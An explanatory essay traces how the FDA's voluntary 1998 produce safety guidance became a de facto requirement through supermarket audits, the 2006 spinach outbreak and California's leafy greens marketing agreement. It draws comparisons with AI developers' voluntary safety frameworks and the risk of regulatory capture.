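# How voluntary US produce safety guidance became an industry requirement, and what that suggests about voluntary AI safety frameworks

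## Guidance, private audits and AI safety frameworks

Guidance is advice that a government agency publishes without the force of law. In October 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which oversees most American food apart from meat and poultry, and the Department of Agriculture published guidance for farms and packing houses that handle fresh fruit and vegetables. Within a year, supermarkets began to require an audit of the recommended practices as a condition of sale, so farms that sold to those supermarkets had to follow the advice.

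Companies that develop the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems now publish their own voluntary safety policies, and legislators, customers and government agencies have started to attach consequences to them. Produce safety guidance and AI safety policies are both examples of hardening, the process by which a voluntary norm gains consequences for those who ignore it, but the produce case is more than two decades further along.

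### Why raw produce is hard to make safe

Much of food safety depends on heat. Cooking chicken or ground beef to the right temperature kills the bacteria on it, which makes up for earlier mistakes by a farm, slaughterhouse or trucking firm. But salad greens, melons and most berries are eaten raw. Washing removes some bacteria but does not reliably remove all of them, because they cling to rough rinds and lodge in the cut edges of leaves.

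Produce can become contaminated almost anywhere between the field and the shop. Irrigation water may carry runoff from a cattle pasture, and a grower may spread manure that has not composted for long enough. Wild pigs and birds wander through the rows, and a picker with no sink nearby may pass on a virus. In the packing house, shared wash water can carry bacteria from one dirty melon to hundreds of clean ones. A dirty truck or display case can also contaminate clean produce. The practices meant to reduce these risks are called Good Agricultural Practices, or GAPs, and cover water, manure, worker hygiene, sanitation and transport.

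Testing the finished product can miss contamination because bacteria sit in patches. A laboratory can test a few dozen leaves from a field and miss the contaminated row. The economist Spencer Henson notes in *Lessons from Private Food Safety Standards as a Governance Mechanism*, a background paper for the World Bank, that food safety is hardest to manage where end-product tests cannot verify it or are prohibitively expensive. Economists call safety of this kind a credence characteristic, a quality that the buyer has to take on trust. A supermarket can still check how the farm grew the lettuce.

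### Guidance and regulation

A federal regulation has the force of law, so the government can enforce it against anyone who breaks it. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires an agency issuing a regulation to publish a proposal, accept public comments, respond to them, and state the legal basis for the final rule.

The FDA says on its *Guidances* page that guidance documents give its "current thinking", that they generally don't bind the FDA or the public, and that a firm may take another approach if it satisfies the law. When the FDA made rules for its own use of guidance, it wrote in the Federal Register (2000) that a good guidance document "clearly states that it does not establish legally enforceable requirements". But federal law prohibits the sale of adulterated food whatever a guidance document recommends, so a grower who doesn't follow the advice still has to keep the food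 safe by some other means.

Guidance is a form of what lawyers call soft law. In *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Gary Marchant (2019) defines soft law as instruments that set substantive expectations but that government cannot directly enforce. These include private standards, codes of conduct, best practices and certification programs. They can be adopted and revised quickly and applied across borders, so Marchant expected them to fill most of the gap in AI governance for some time. He also identifies three weaknesses: only conscientious firms comply, the wording is often too vague for anyone to measure compliance, and a firm can use a code for "whitewashing", making it look as if somebody is dealing with a problem.

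### Four routes to binding force

A voluntary norm can still come to bind a firm, through purchase contracts, negligence law, pressure from the state, or a later statute.

In the food industry, voluntary standards have become binding mostly through contracts. The legal scholar Anne McNaughton and the sociologist Stewart Lockie, using the European farm standard GLOBALG.A.P. as their case, explain that a standard has no legal force of its own, whoever wrote it, and acquires force only from legislation or a contract (in *Private Actors in Multi-level Governance*). A supermarket that writes "the supplier shall hold a current food safety certificate" into its terms creates a legal obligation for that supplier. In principle the grower can refuse and sell elsewhere, but there may be few other buyers where a few chains buy most of the crop. Henson describes standards in such markets as "de facto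 mandatory". Chains can also tell their suppliers to buy only from certified firms, which extends the requirement to farms that never deal directly with a supermarket.

A de facto requirement is a practice that no law demands but that a firm must follow to sell, get insurance or avoid liability. McNaughton and Lockie distinguish it from a legal requirement. A grower who fails the audit loses a customer but is not fined. A grower who thinks the demand is abusive has no agency decision to challenge and must rely on competition law or the rules on unfair contracts. Insurers can impose conditions similarly. Marchant reports that some made risk management programs a condition of liability coverage for nanotechnology.

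A customer who falls ill can sue for negligence, and the court asks whether the firm took the care that a reasonable firm would have taken, which lawyers call the standard of care. Both sides can cite published guidance. American courts usually treat it as evidence but not as decisive, so a jury may find a firm careless even though it followed every recommendation. McNaughton and Lockie make the general point that where the law holds a retailer responsible for unsafe goods, proving compliance with a standard is one way for the retailer to show that it met its duty. Britain strengthened this incentive in 1990 with a "due diligence" defense for food businesses, and Henson traces the origin of private food standards largely to that change. The defense rewards a firm for being able to prove that it took care, and certificates may work well as proof even if the audits behind them were poor.

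Officials can press firms to follow a voluntary norm without making it law. According to Henson, regulators in the European Union were told to consider a firm's private controls when judging how much risk the firm posed. In the United States, Attorney General Jeff Sessions objected to using guidance to pressure private parties. He wrote in November 2017 that the Justice Department had issued documents that "effectively bind private parties without undergoing the rulemaking process". The department then told its lawyers to stop relying on guidance to establish civil violations, according to Food Safety News' *Sessions clears way for food companies to ignore FDA guidance* (2018).

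*Do FDA guidance documents skirt the regulatory process* (Food Safety News, 2017) reports a related complaint from the Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market group that has litigated against the FDA. The group argued that businesses cannot safely ignore the agency's guidance, yet cannot get a court to review it because it is informal. The group has an obvious interest in weaker regulation, but its point matters to anyone who cares about accountability, because a norm that firms must follow in practice can avoid the checks that apply to laws. A firm can also expose itself to state pressure by advertising a code and then breaking it. Marchant lists government action against unfair or deceptive business practices among the indirect ways to enforce soft law.

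The remaining way for voluntary guidance to become a requirement is through a later statute. In 2018, a committee of Britain's House of Lords recommended a voluntary AI code that might in time form the basis for regulation. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the AI governance research center GovAI, describes AI developers' own policies as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act.

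These routes probably reinforce one another. Once most buyers demand a practice, a court can more easily treat it as what a reasonable firm does, and a legislature can make it law without much protest from the firms that already comply.

### Who checks the farm

Suppose a farm grows romaine lettuce for a supermarket chain, and the chain wants to know whether the farm tests its irrigation water. In a first-party audit, the farm's own manager works through a checklist, looks up the test results and signs a declaration. In a second-party audit, the chain sends its own inspector to look at the records and the well. In a third-party audit, an inspector from a third company scores the farm against an audit scheme (a written standard with a checklist and scoring rules). If the farm passes, it gets a certificate it can show to every buyer who accepts the scheme. The farm often chooses and pays the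 auditing company.

Henson explains how British retailers came to prefer the third arrangement. After the due diligence defense was introduced, a supplier's word no longer gave them enough assurance, so the big chains hired inspection teams. The teams were expensive, especially as chains bought from farther away, and switching suppliers was slow because each new one had to be inspected. The chains did not want to compete on safety, so they pooled the work in shared standards that outside auditors could apply. In the late 1990s European retailers set up the scheme for farms that is now GLOBALG.A.P. But schemes multiplied, and a grower with several customers could have to pay for several audits of the same field. An industry body, the Global Food Safety Initiative, began to benchmark the schemes so that one certificate would be enough. Some large buyers now doubt that the recognized schemes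 are equivalent and have gone back to naming particular ones or adding their own demands.

Cost drove these changes at least as much as accuracy did. A cheaper audit can reach more farms, but the outside auditor may not find as much as the chain's own inspector used to. Scheme owners and auditors also have different incentives. Henson argues that "self-regulation" is the wrong name for the system, because customers are governing their suppliers, and the schemes compete for the confidence of those customers. Scheme owners therefore have reason to want strict audits, but an auditing company that depends on the farm for next year's fee has reason to be lenient.

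### What an AI safety framework contains

An AI safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it will test its most capable models for severe risks and what it will do at given risk levels. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined twelve such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The recurring parts are capability thresholds, security against theft of the model, safeguards against misuse, and conditions for halting deployment or development. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI's ability to speed up AI research. In each area, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it would significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, and the "Critical" threshold if it could create an unprecedented kind of threat. Severe harm means thousands of people dead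 or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model reaches High in biology, for instance, if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI runs automated tests on every model the policy covers before deployment, and can add slower studies, such as laboratory trials or attempts by experts to draw out dangerous abilities.

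The results go to an internal Safety Advisory Group, which considers whether the model has crossed a threshold and whether the planned safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A High model must meet that condition before release, and a Critical model must also meet it during development. The group makes recommendations, company leadership decides, and a board committee provides oversight. OpenAI brings in outside evaluators when it thinks a case warrants them and they are available. It also reserves the right to relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protections, so long as it announces the change, judges that overall risk will not meaningfully rise, and stays more protective than the rival. The policy had its hardest test so far in 2026, with GPT-6 Astra. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated the model Critical for cybersecurity,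 the company's first at that level, and delayed parts of its development and release while strengthening protections. OpenAI then judged those protections sufficient and released Astra two days later. The equivalent on a lettuce farm would be a first-party audit, though this one did delay the product.

### Protection or capture

AI developers write safety frameworks for themselves, unlike the FDA, which wrote its produce guidance for others to follow. Some developers still expect outsiders to play a larger role. Anthropic describes its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) as a "voluntary framework" and says it cannot commit to its industry-wide recommendations unless other developers do the same. It would like third parties to judge whether each leading developer has made an adequate case for a system's safety. Until governments set that up, it suggests, standards bodies and auditors might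 review those cases and enforce quality by voluntary means. This arrangement would resemble the private audits of produce growers.

Any prediction about AI frameworks based on the produce history is an inference from one industry to a very different one. To explain what makes the change from voluntary guidance to requirement protect the public or serve the firms, we need to define both outcomes. A protective standard makes harm less likely for people who had no say in the contract, such as the family that eats the salad or the hospital whose computers an AI-assisted attacker might shut down. Capture occurs when a rule or its enforcement serves the firms it governs at the expense of the public it should protect.

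Capture can happen without a bribe. It can come from an auditor's worry about losing a client, or from a checklist that a farm can pass on paperwork alone. A statute that requires only what the largest firms already do might be another case. Capture is different from plain failure, such as when an audit misses a hazard that nobody yet understood, which need not benefit any firm. It also differs somewhat from Henson's concern that private standards follow the interests of dominant firms and may take little account of weaker parties in the supply chain, because a standard could badly hurt small growers and still make lettuce safer.

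How binding a safety norm has become is a separate question from whether it protects people. Every supermarket in the country could require a certificate that is poor evidence of conditions in the packing house, and a guide that nobody enforces could persuade growers to move their wells away from cattle. Contracts, court filings and statutes make it fairly easy to find out what happens to a firm that ignores a norm. It is much harder to establish whether fewer people are harmed because firms follow it, since outbreaks are irregular and have many causes, and most of the catastrophes that AI frameworks address have never happened.

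## The 1998 produce guide and the supermarkets that required audits

The guide followed a run of outbreaks in the mid-1990s. In 1995 people caught E. coli O157:H7, a strain of gut bacteria that can cause kidney failure, from California lettuce. In 1996 Guatemalan raspberries carrying the parasite Cyclospora sickened 1,465 people in the United States and Canada, and unpasteurized apple juice infected 66 people with the same E. coli strain, killing one. Guatemalan raspberries caused another outbreak in 1997. *Food Safety Requirements for Produce Growers* (Minor, Hawkes and colleagues, 2019), a study for the Department of Agriculture (USDA), credits the lettuce and raspberry outbreaks with making people aware that produce could carry dangerous microbes.

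According to the FDA's *Guide to Minimize Microbial Food Safety Hazards for Fresh Fruits and Vegetables* (1998), fresh produce accounted for a small but growing share of reported outbreaks, and there were no estimates of how often it made people ill.

President Bill Clinton announced a general food safety initiative in a radio address in January 1997. In May, federal agencies sent him a report that named produce as an area of concern. On October 2 he announced a separate initiative for fruit and vegetables, and gave the health and agriculture departments one year to write guidance on good agricultural practices "in cooperation with the agricultural community".

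The FDA and USDA took a working draft to public meetings in November and December 1997, published a proposed guide on April 13, 1998, and held three more meetings in May. They received about 40 letters. The FDA revised the text, added a written analysis of the comments that went beyond the text to the public docket, and issued the final guide on October 26, about three weeks late. This process was much like the one for a regulation, and it gave growers a real chance to object. The supermarkets that later made the advice a condition of sale had no obligation to hear growers' objections.

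Some of the advice had started in the industry. Western Growers, a trade association for produce farmers, published voluntary food safety guidelines before the FDA did, and calls them the "seminal document" for all that followed. This is the association's view of its own work, but Jim Hollyer, a University of Hawaii specialist, also dated an industry checklist to 1997 in Danninger's *Isle farmers resist food safety guidelines* (2002), a Honolulu Star-Bulletin report. The FDA and USDA acknowledged the earlier efforts and wrote that they intended to build on them.

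The state of the science is one likely reason the government chose advice over regulation. Makers of processed food were already using HACCP (Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points), in which a company identifies each hazard and builds in a step, such as cooking, to control it, but raw produce has no such step. The agencies also had little data on what farms were doing, and when the FDA released the guide, it was still planning a survey to find out.

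### What the agencies recommended

Much of the guide is about water. The agencies advised growers to find out where their water came from, keep wells in good repair and fence livestock away from them. A grower unsure of the water's quality might switch from sprinklers to drip or furrow irrigation, so that less water touched the part people eat.

The agencies recommended that packing houses use water that met drinking standards and change it as often as necessary. The agencies had particular reason to worry about wash tanks, because investigators had traced two Salmonella outbreaks from tomatoes, in 1990 and 1993, to a single packing facility where a water bath was the likely source. At least 300 people fell ill. The guide also advised putting tomatoes, apples and celery into water warmer than the produce, because colder water creates a pressure difference that can pull bacteria inside, where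 washing is unlikely to remove them.

The agencies preferred composted manure to raw manure, since the heat of a well-run compost heap kills most pathogens within days. They advised growers not to spread raw manure during the growing season and to leave as much time as possible between spreading it and harvesting. Some researchers had found pathogens that survived in raw manure for a year or longer.

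The agencies advised training workers to wash their hands properly and keeping anyone with diarrhea away from the produce. They also advised letting workers use the toilet whenever they needed to, not only on breaks, because people who can't get to a toilet may relieve themselves in the field. The sanitation advice covered bins, knives, packing lines and pests. For transport, the agencies suggested checking what a truck had carried before, since it might have been livestock.

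The guide ends with traceback, the ability to follow a box of produce back to the farm that grew it. Traceback can help investigators find and remove the source of an outbreak, though it can't prevent the first illnesses.

### Why nobody could audit the text as written

The agencies wrote in the preface that the guide "does not have the force and effect of law" and "is not subject to enforcement".

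The guide's wording left most decisions to the grower. The FDA wrote that the guide would reduce hazards if operators applied it "as appropriate and feasible" to their own farms. Under the guide, irrigation water should be "adequate for its intended use", with "adequate" defined almost circularly as "that which is needed to accomplish the intended purpose in keeping with good practice". Water that touches the edible part of a plant "may need to be better" than water that barely touches it.

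An auditor inspecting a lettuce farm's irrigation pond with only this text would not know how much better the water should be or how to measure it. A grower who had never tested the pond and one who tested it every week could both reasonably claim to be following the guide.

The guide was vague for good reasons. The quality of stream water can change from hour to hour, so a grower may learn very little from one sample, and a clean result for bacteria doesn't rule out viruses or parasites. The FDA concluded that microbial testing of farm water "may be of limited usefulness" and that growers "may elect to test". The guide also had to apply to growers of almost every crop, in the United States and abroad.

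Parts of the guide were firmer. An auditor could check whether packing-house water met the drinking-water standard, or whether a grower had spread raw manure in midseason. In some places the agencies referred growers to laws that inspectors could already enforce, such as the workplace rules on field toilets and the environmental rules on sewage sludge. But the guide set no pass-fail standard for irrigation water, which may be the hardest hazard for a grower to control, and there was none until someone else set it.

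### Safeway, Albertsons and the growers

In April 1999, six months after the final guide, Safeway began requiring audits from its suppliers of "high risk" produce. Minor and colleagues describe it as the first American grocery chain to do so. Safeway applied the term first to leaf lettuce, then to other items, and eventually to all produce. Danninger reported that the company wrote to suppliers that year to tell them it would move toward requiring certification for everything it bought.

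Albertsons went further in December. The chain, which had about 1,700 stores, told suppliers that it would require independent certification of all produce by April 20, 2000, including produce that people cook. According to Supermarket News' *Albertson's Takes Steps to Ensure Safety of Produce* (1999), each supplier had to write a safety manual, audit itself against the manual, post the results on a website or somewhere similar, and have a third-party auditor verify that it followed good agricultural practices. Albertsons asked growers and shippers to base this work on the FDA's guide, fourteen months after the agencies wrote that nobody would enforce it.

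Many suppliers missed Albertsons' deadline, and the chain was still working to bring them into compliance in June 2001, according to the Associated Press article *Grocers concerned by food scares demand inspections of growers* (2001). A chain that size could hardly have dropped them all at once and kept its shelves full. Safeway was still phasing in its own requirement crop by crop, and let suppliers choose among three auditing firms it had approved. Publix, a large chain in the Southeast, had recently adopted a requirement too, and Wal-Mart, Kroger and A&P were considering one.

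The pressure reached growers unevenly. In New Jersey, farmers began to adopt food safety practices in 1999 after supermarkets asked them to, according to Rutgers NJAES, the state university's agricultural experiment station. The state's agriculture department then developed an audit system with the station's help. In Hawaii, which had more than 2,100 produce farms, only a handful had passed an audit by July 2002. Growers there worried about the paperwork and the cost, which could range from $150 to $1,500 per audit. Hollyer warned Danninger that growers would find it harder and harder to sell their crops. Craig Bowden, who owned a California firm that performed audits, said buyers were saying little in public, but he expected their quiet insistence to become a formal requirement in time.

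Audit requirements took much longer to spread than the events of 1999 might suggest. Researchers at Cornell University interviewed nine retailers for Minor and colleagues between December 2016 and February 2017. All nine required audits, but most had started only in the previous five to eight years, after later outbreaks. Only two had started before the 2006 spinach outbreak. The sample is too small to represent the industry statistically, though it ranged from independent stores to large multi-region chains.

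Many farms were not audited. In surveys from 2015 and 2016, about 30 percent of the growers that a later federal rule would cover had had a third-party audit in the previous two years. Among farms with more than $5 million in average produce sales, the share was 63 percent. Audits were becoming a requirement in practice for selling to big chains, but farmers could still sell their vegetables elsewhere without one.

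### How advice about water became fifteen points

Someone had to turn the FDA's guide into questions before auditors could use it. In 2001, one trade group, the United Fresh Fruit and Vegetable Association, was drafting a food safety questionnaire based on the guide to help growers see where their farms needed more work. The drafters stressed that there were no right or wrong answers, but supermarkets that wanted to choose between suppliers needed a pass-or-fail result.

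After numerous requests from the produce industry, USDA worked with an association of state inspection agencies on a program to check whether suppliers followed the FDA's guide. USDA tested a draft checklist in August 2001 and formally started the audits in January 2002. New Jersey's system became part of the program. North Dakota State University's *Increasing Food Safety on the Farm with Good Agricultural Practices* describes the program as a "market-access tool" that runs on user fees. USDA, which had helped write the voluntary guide, was now charging farms to verify that they followed it. Some buyers later insisted on private audits instead.

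USDA presents the program as voluntary and warns that it does not guarantee that produce is free of contamination. The program's checklist (USDA, 2022) still names the 1998 guide as its basis, and it turns the guide's advice on irrigation water into scored items. A farm earns 15 points for a document showing that someone assessed the quality of its irrigation water. It can earn another 15 for an assessment of the water it uses to apply chemicals and liquid fertilizer, and 15 more for protecting its irrigation water from contamination "if necessary".

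The checklist item gave the auditor beside the pond something to mark yes or no, but it also changed what the auditor was judging. The agencies had wanted growers to consider whether their water was good enough for the crop and the way they irrigated it. The auditor checks whether the grower has an assessment, and the checklist item sets no limit on how many bacteria the water may contain.

The scoring has some odd results. The farm section is worth 190 points, and a farm passes with 80 percent, or 152. A farm that had done neither water assessment would lose 30 points and could still pass with 160 if it earned every other point. But a farm with no documented food safety program fails automatically, however clean its water is. The auditor can also fail a farm on the spot for an immediate safety risk, such as obviously filthy water, so the missing assessments matter more when the water looks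 fine.

Other advice became stricter in the USDA checklist. The agencies had told growers to "maximize" the time between spreading raw manure and harvest, without giving a number of days. The checklist requires growers to work raw manure into the soil at least two weeks before planting and 120 days before harvest, which is much easier to check. A farm that uses no manure or sewage sludge gets all 35 points in that part for a single answer. This gives growers who think mainly about the score a reason to stop using manure, even though the agencies had described it as a safe and effective fertilizer when properly treated.

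Private auditors used similar methods. In the farm audits of PrimusLabs, a California testing and auditing company, a question might be worth 5, 10, 15 or 20 points, and the farm got either all of them or none. An auditor couldn't give partial credit to a grower who had partly dealt with a hazard, or who had used a different method that worked.

Growers now routinely test their water. Rutgers NJAES reports that those in New Jersey do so two or three times a season. Minor and colleagues list water testing among the practices that retailers require. The FDA had doubted that growers would learn much from such tests, but the Associated Press reported in 2001 that tests of irrigation water were detecting contamination.

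### Why the chains wanted audits

Supermarkets had a lot to lose from an outbreak and little control over the farms where one might start. Customers tend to blame the store where they bought the food, and Minor and colleagues found that retailers felt they had to act after an outbreak to regain public confidence. Danninger traced the large buyers' interest in certified farms to a spate of lawsuits over contaminated food.

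An audit also cost the chain very little, since most chains didn't help suppliers pay for it. Of the nine retailers in the later interviews, two gave direct financial help to small local suppliers and one paid a higher price to cover the added cost of safety. Wegmans, a chain in the Northeast, ran free training days for growers and gave small growers $400 toward a completed audit.

Some people in the business also hoped to avoid government regulation. Eric Engbeck managed farm certification at Scientific Certification Systems, an auditing firm approved by Albertsons. He told the Associated Press that the industry didn't want the government to "come in and lay out regulations", and that if the industry solved the problem voluntarily, the government might have no reason to. Engbeck's firm sold audits, and he was speaking for an industry that mostly had to meet the supermarkets' demands. Still,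 if others in the industry agreed with him, private audits were partly a way to avoid regulation. Caroline Smith DeWaal of the Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, called auditing a good step but said a voluntary system could not assure consumers that their produce was safe.

In October 2001, food safety consultants Richard Stier and Nancy Nagle published *Growers Beware: Adopt GAPs or Else* in Food Safety Magazine. They warned that in certain areas certification "will be mandatory for people to do business". Certification could help growers reach new markets, and they might lose existing ones without it.

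The consultants also warned growers about liability. They pointed to Odwalla, whose apple juice had caused the 1996 outbreak, and to Sara Lee, whose cooked meat had caused another. They argued that both companies paid much heavier penalties because they had failed to follow best practices. Neither company was a produce farm, and the article cites no court ruling to support the argument. But a grower who read it would have learned that customers and courts could make it expensive to ignore voluntary advice.

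Stier and Nagle also warned auditors and growers against treating good agricultural practices as "an exercise in recordkeeping", which they believed had already happened with ISO 9000, an international quality management standard. They wrote that the safety program would suffer if the documents came first. Their concern seems reasonable, since the USDA checklist made a missing written program an automatic failure.

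### Enforcement by refusing to buy

Growers still faced some government enforcement. The government couldn't punish a farm for ignoring the guide, but it still policed the food itself. In May 2000 the FDA began a survey of 1,000 samples of American produce that people usually eat raw, such as cantaloupe, lettuce and tomatoes. By the end of July 2001 it had analyzed 767 of them and classed 12, or 1.6 percent, as "violative", as Food Safety Magazine reported alongside the consultants' article. The FDA was looking for the levels of contamination that poor farm practices might cause, but it didn't check whether anybody had followed the guide.

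Supermarkets did check growers' practices, or relied on someone else's check, and their penalty was to stop buying. Four of the nine retailers in the Cornell interviews had lost suppliers that couldn't afford to meet their safety demands or chose not to. These were mostly small growers, who had fewer acres to spread the cost over. Wegmans set a final deadline of September 30, 2013 for all its produce growers. Its produce safety manager said in Food Safety Magazine's *Wegmans Requires Produce Suppliers to Follow Best Food Safety Practices* (2013) that if a grower missed the date, "we'll look at reinstatement after they've passed an inspection." But some retailers enforced their requirements loosely, letting store managers buy from small local farms that hadn't gone through the company's usual system.

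The chains enforced their own version of the guide. The FDA had left growers free to reduce a hazard in some other way, but supermarkets wanted a certificate. Minor and colleagues note that buyers who spoke of requiring an audit often saw only whether the farm had passed. Such a buyer would know that a lettuce farm had scored at least 80 percent, but might not know whether it had lost points over untested water or a site map.

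The audits led to some changes that probably made food safer. After an inspection in Washington State, a farmer moved a lettuce field away from a septic system that sometimes overflowed, although nobody had fined him or taken him to court. Packers in Mexico enclosed their sheds to keep contamination out. These are anecdotes, and the inspectors told the Associated Press that nothing guaranteed that suppliers would fix the problems identified in an inspection.

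Outbreaks continued. By 2004, according to Western Growers, the industry had decided in meetings with the FDA that the general guidance was not specific enough, and it began organizing separate guidelines for leafy greens, green onions, herbs, cantaloupes and tomatoes. The leafy greens industry adopted binding rules only after the 2006 spinach outbreak.

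## The 2006 spinach outbreak and the California leafy greens agreement

On September 8, 2006, health officials in Wisconsin identified a cluster of E. coli O157:H7 infections. By September 14, eight states had reported 50 cases, and many patients remembered eating bagged spinach in the week before they fell ill. The FDA advised consumers that day not to eat bagged spinach, and extended the advice to all fresh spinach the next day. According to USDA economist Linda Calvin's *Outbreak Linked to Spinach Forces Reassessment of Food Safety Practices* (2007), the agency had never made such a sweeping announcement about an American fruit or vegetable.

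The announcement was only advice, as the 1998 guide had been, but stores and restaurants immediately took spinach off their shelves and menus. Nobody in the United States sold fresh spinach for five days, and growers in California's main producing region shipped none for about two weeks. The FDA lifted most of its warning on September 29. FDA official David Acheson said that spinach was "as safe as it was before this event", according to the Los Angeles Times' *FDA Gives Spinach a Qualified OK*.

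The outbreak made 205 people ill and killed three, according to the California Food Emergency Response Team's *Investigation of an Escherichia coli O157:H7 Outbreak Associated with Dole Pre-Packaged Spinach* (2007), the final report of a joint state and FDA team. Thirty-one patients developed a severe kind of kidney failure. Children were at particular risk. The CDC's *2006 E. coli Outbreak Linked to Fresh Spinach* (2006), which covered the first 199 cases, reported kidney failure in 29 percent of patients under 18 and 8 percent of those aged 18 to 59.

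### What auditors had seen of the four farms

Some patients still had spinach in their refrigerators, which gave investigators an unusually good start. They tested 44 packages and found the outbreak strain in 13, all of them Dole baby spinach. Eleven of the 13 still had product codes, and all 11 codes were from a single shift on August 15 at a plant run by Natural Selection Foods, which packed spinach for 30 companies.

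Four fields had supplied baby spinach to that shift. Investigators found the strain in river water, cattle feces and wild pig feces near one of the fields, on the Paicines Ranch in San Benito County. The suspect spinach came from 2.8 acres and made up about 1,000 of the 36,700 pounds of baby spinach that the plant used during the shift. But the plant didn't keep spinach from different fields separate, so the suspect leaves could have gone into any of roughly 42,000 Dole bags.

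Nobody found out how the bacteria reached the spinach. Investigators arrived about a month after the harvest, and the nearest sample matching the outbreak strain came from just under a mile from the field. Pigs might have carried the bacteria into the field, or river water might have seeped into the groundwater that fed the irrigation wells.

Mission Organics, which leased the Paicines field, had not arranged a third-party audit there since taking over the lease. PrimusLabs had audited the growers of the other three fields between April and August of that year.

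The evidence that an audit would have prevented the outbreak is weak. Investigators found E. coli O157:H7 near all four fields, although only the Paicines samples matched the outbreak strain. One of the audited ranches had passed in June, but when investigators visited in the fall, it was irrigating from a well with a damaged casing. A laboratory had tested the Paicines well water two weeks before the harvest and detected no E. coli, so an auditor checking the records would have seen a clean result. An auditor who walked around the ranch might have worried about the pigs or about wells that lacked a protective seal, but nobody can say whether that would have changed anything.

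The missing audit does show that buyers were still applying their own requirement unevenly seven years after Safeway introduced it. Mission Organics sold everything it grew at Paicines to Natural Selection Foods, which did business as Earthbound Farm. Earthbound also owned 42.5 percent of Mission Organics, according to a lawyer for Mission Organics. Earthbound audited its harvest crews every week but bought from a ranch that no outside auditor had inspected while Mission Organics was growing there.

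The processing plant had many written procedures, including a HACCP plan, but the California Food Emergency Response Team found that managers had brought them from another plant without adapting them. Staff were supposed to test for cleanliness every day but did not do so from August 15 to August 25. Investigators found no source of contamination in the plant, but found conditions that could have helped bacteria spread.

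### A voluntary agreement with binding terms

Growers with no connection to Paicines lost money too. Five months after the outbreak, sales of bagged spinach were still 27 percent below the previous year's level. A single grower's mistake or bad luck could hurt everyone, so careful growers had a reason to want rules that the others couldn't ignore. The FDA also told the industry to take the lead and raised the possibility of regulation if it didn't, California legislators called for mandatory standards, and a group of large buyers demanded improvements.

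Under state law, the industry could adopt binding rules through either a marketing order or a marketing agreement. Growers vote on a marketing order, and the result applies even to those who voted against it. A marketing agreement binds only the companies that sign it. The industry, led by Western Growers, chose an agreement and left open the possibility of an order later. The California Leafy Green Products Handler Marketing Agreement, or LGMA, took effect on February 10, 2007, according to a federal notice republished by Justia (2011).

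The signatories are handlers, the firms that move greens from farms to shops and restaurants. By April 1, 2007, 71 handlers had joined, accounting for more than 99 percent of California's leafy greens. Joining is voluntary, but members must follow the rules and may accept California greens only from growers who follow them too. A lettuce farmer who has signed nothing therefore has to comply to sell to almost any handler in the state. The agreement does not cover farmers who sell at roadside stands and farmers' markets, or the imported greens that members sell.

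A handler can withdraw at the end of any year if it has paid its fees and is not in violation. But it would have to explain to supermarkets why it had left a program that nearly all its competitors belong to. Leaving would have been much easier if only half the industry had joined.

### Who sets the limits and who checks them

The LGMA replaced much of the 1998 guide's general advice, such as its call for "adequate" irrigation water, with numerical requirements. Growers had to test well water before production and every month during the season. The tests counted generic E. coli, mostly harmless strains that indicate fecal contamination, and growers had to act if the count passed set thresholds.

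These limits were easier to enforce, but the evidence behind them was still weak. The industry borrowed the water standard from the Environmental Protection Agency's rules for recreational water because it had no better data on irrigation. Generic E. coli also doesn't reliably indicate whether the dangerous O157:H7 strain is present, so a grower could pass the water test with contaminated water.

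By June 2008, growers also had to wait a year after applying raw manure before planting leafy greens, and they couldn't harvest within 30 feet of flooding. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Comparison of GAPs Governing the Growing and Harvesting of Fresh Produce* compared these rules with five other sets of standards and called the FDA's 1998 guide "woefully out of date".

Industry scientists wrote the limits. State and federal agencies and a panel of outside scientists reviewed them, and a board of handlers accepted them. The FDA reviewed the document but doesn't endorse private safety plans. Insurance Journal (2007) reported that the inspection program would verify that handlers were complying with "their own standards".

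The California Department of Food and Agriculture's *California Leafy Green Products Handler Marketing Agreement* (2008) sets out the board's powers. Handlers elect up to 13 of their own to the board, and the department formally appoints them and may add one member of the public who has no connection to the industry. The board recommends the budget and contracts for inspections, subject to the department's approval. The department can also end the agreement if it isn't serving its purpose.

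The handlers pay for the program. They initially paid about 2 cents for every 50 pounds of greens, and the 2008 terms capped the charge at 5 cents a carton. In the year to March 2024, the program spent about $2.7 million, including just over $1 million on audits and state fees.

State agriculture department inspectors, licensed by USDA, carry out the audits. The farm doesn't choose them, so they have less reason than private auditors to be lenient. But the industry still has some say over what happens after an inspection, because the LGMA's own compliance officer reviews each audit and decides how serious each violation is.

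A member that fails can lose its certification and with it the right to put the program's official mark on shipping papers, where buyers look for it. Under the 2008 terms, a handler that knowingly broke the rules, or repeated a violation after a written warning, lost certification for at least two weeks. After another such violation, it lost certification until it passed a new audit. After a further violation, it could lose certification for at least two years, unless it significantly changed its management and brand. An independent arbiter heard the case before any penalty took effect, and a company couldn't escape the penalty by resigning.

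The agreement also gave members some legal protection. Competitors who jointly decide which farms to buy from might ordinarily face an antitrust suit, but a handler that could show it was following the agreement had a complete defense under state law. That protection was probably necessary for the scheme to work, although it also let the largest companies set conditions that smaller growers had to accept.

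### The buyers who wanted more

Some buyers accepted the LGMA rules as sufficient, but others added their own. Minor and colleagues recount that observers began to worry about an "arms race" in food safety standards. In 2007 a group of large buyers called the Food Safety Leadership Council issued its own farm standards. Its members wanted fields to be at least a mile from any large cattle feeding operation, while the LGMA distance was 400 feet. A farmer with a lettuce field half a mile from a feedlot could satisfy the state's inspectors and still lose these customers.

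The council's standards were also stricter in smaller ways. Growers had to destroy any produce that touched blood or bodily fluids, whereas the LGMA rules only required a policy for dealing with it. The council also wanted a soil analysis if the land had ever been used for anything other than growing produce.

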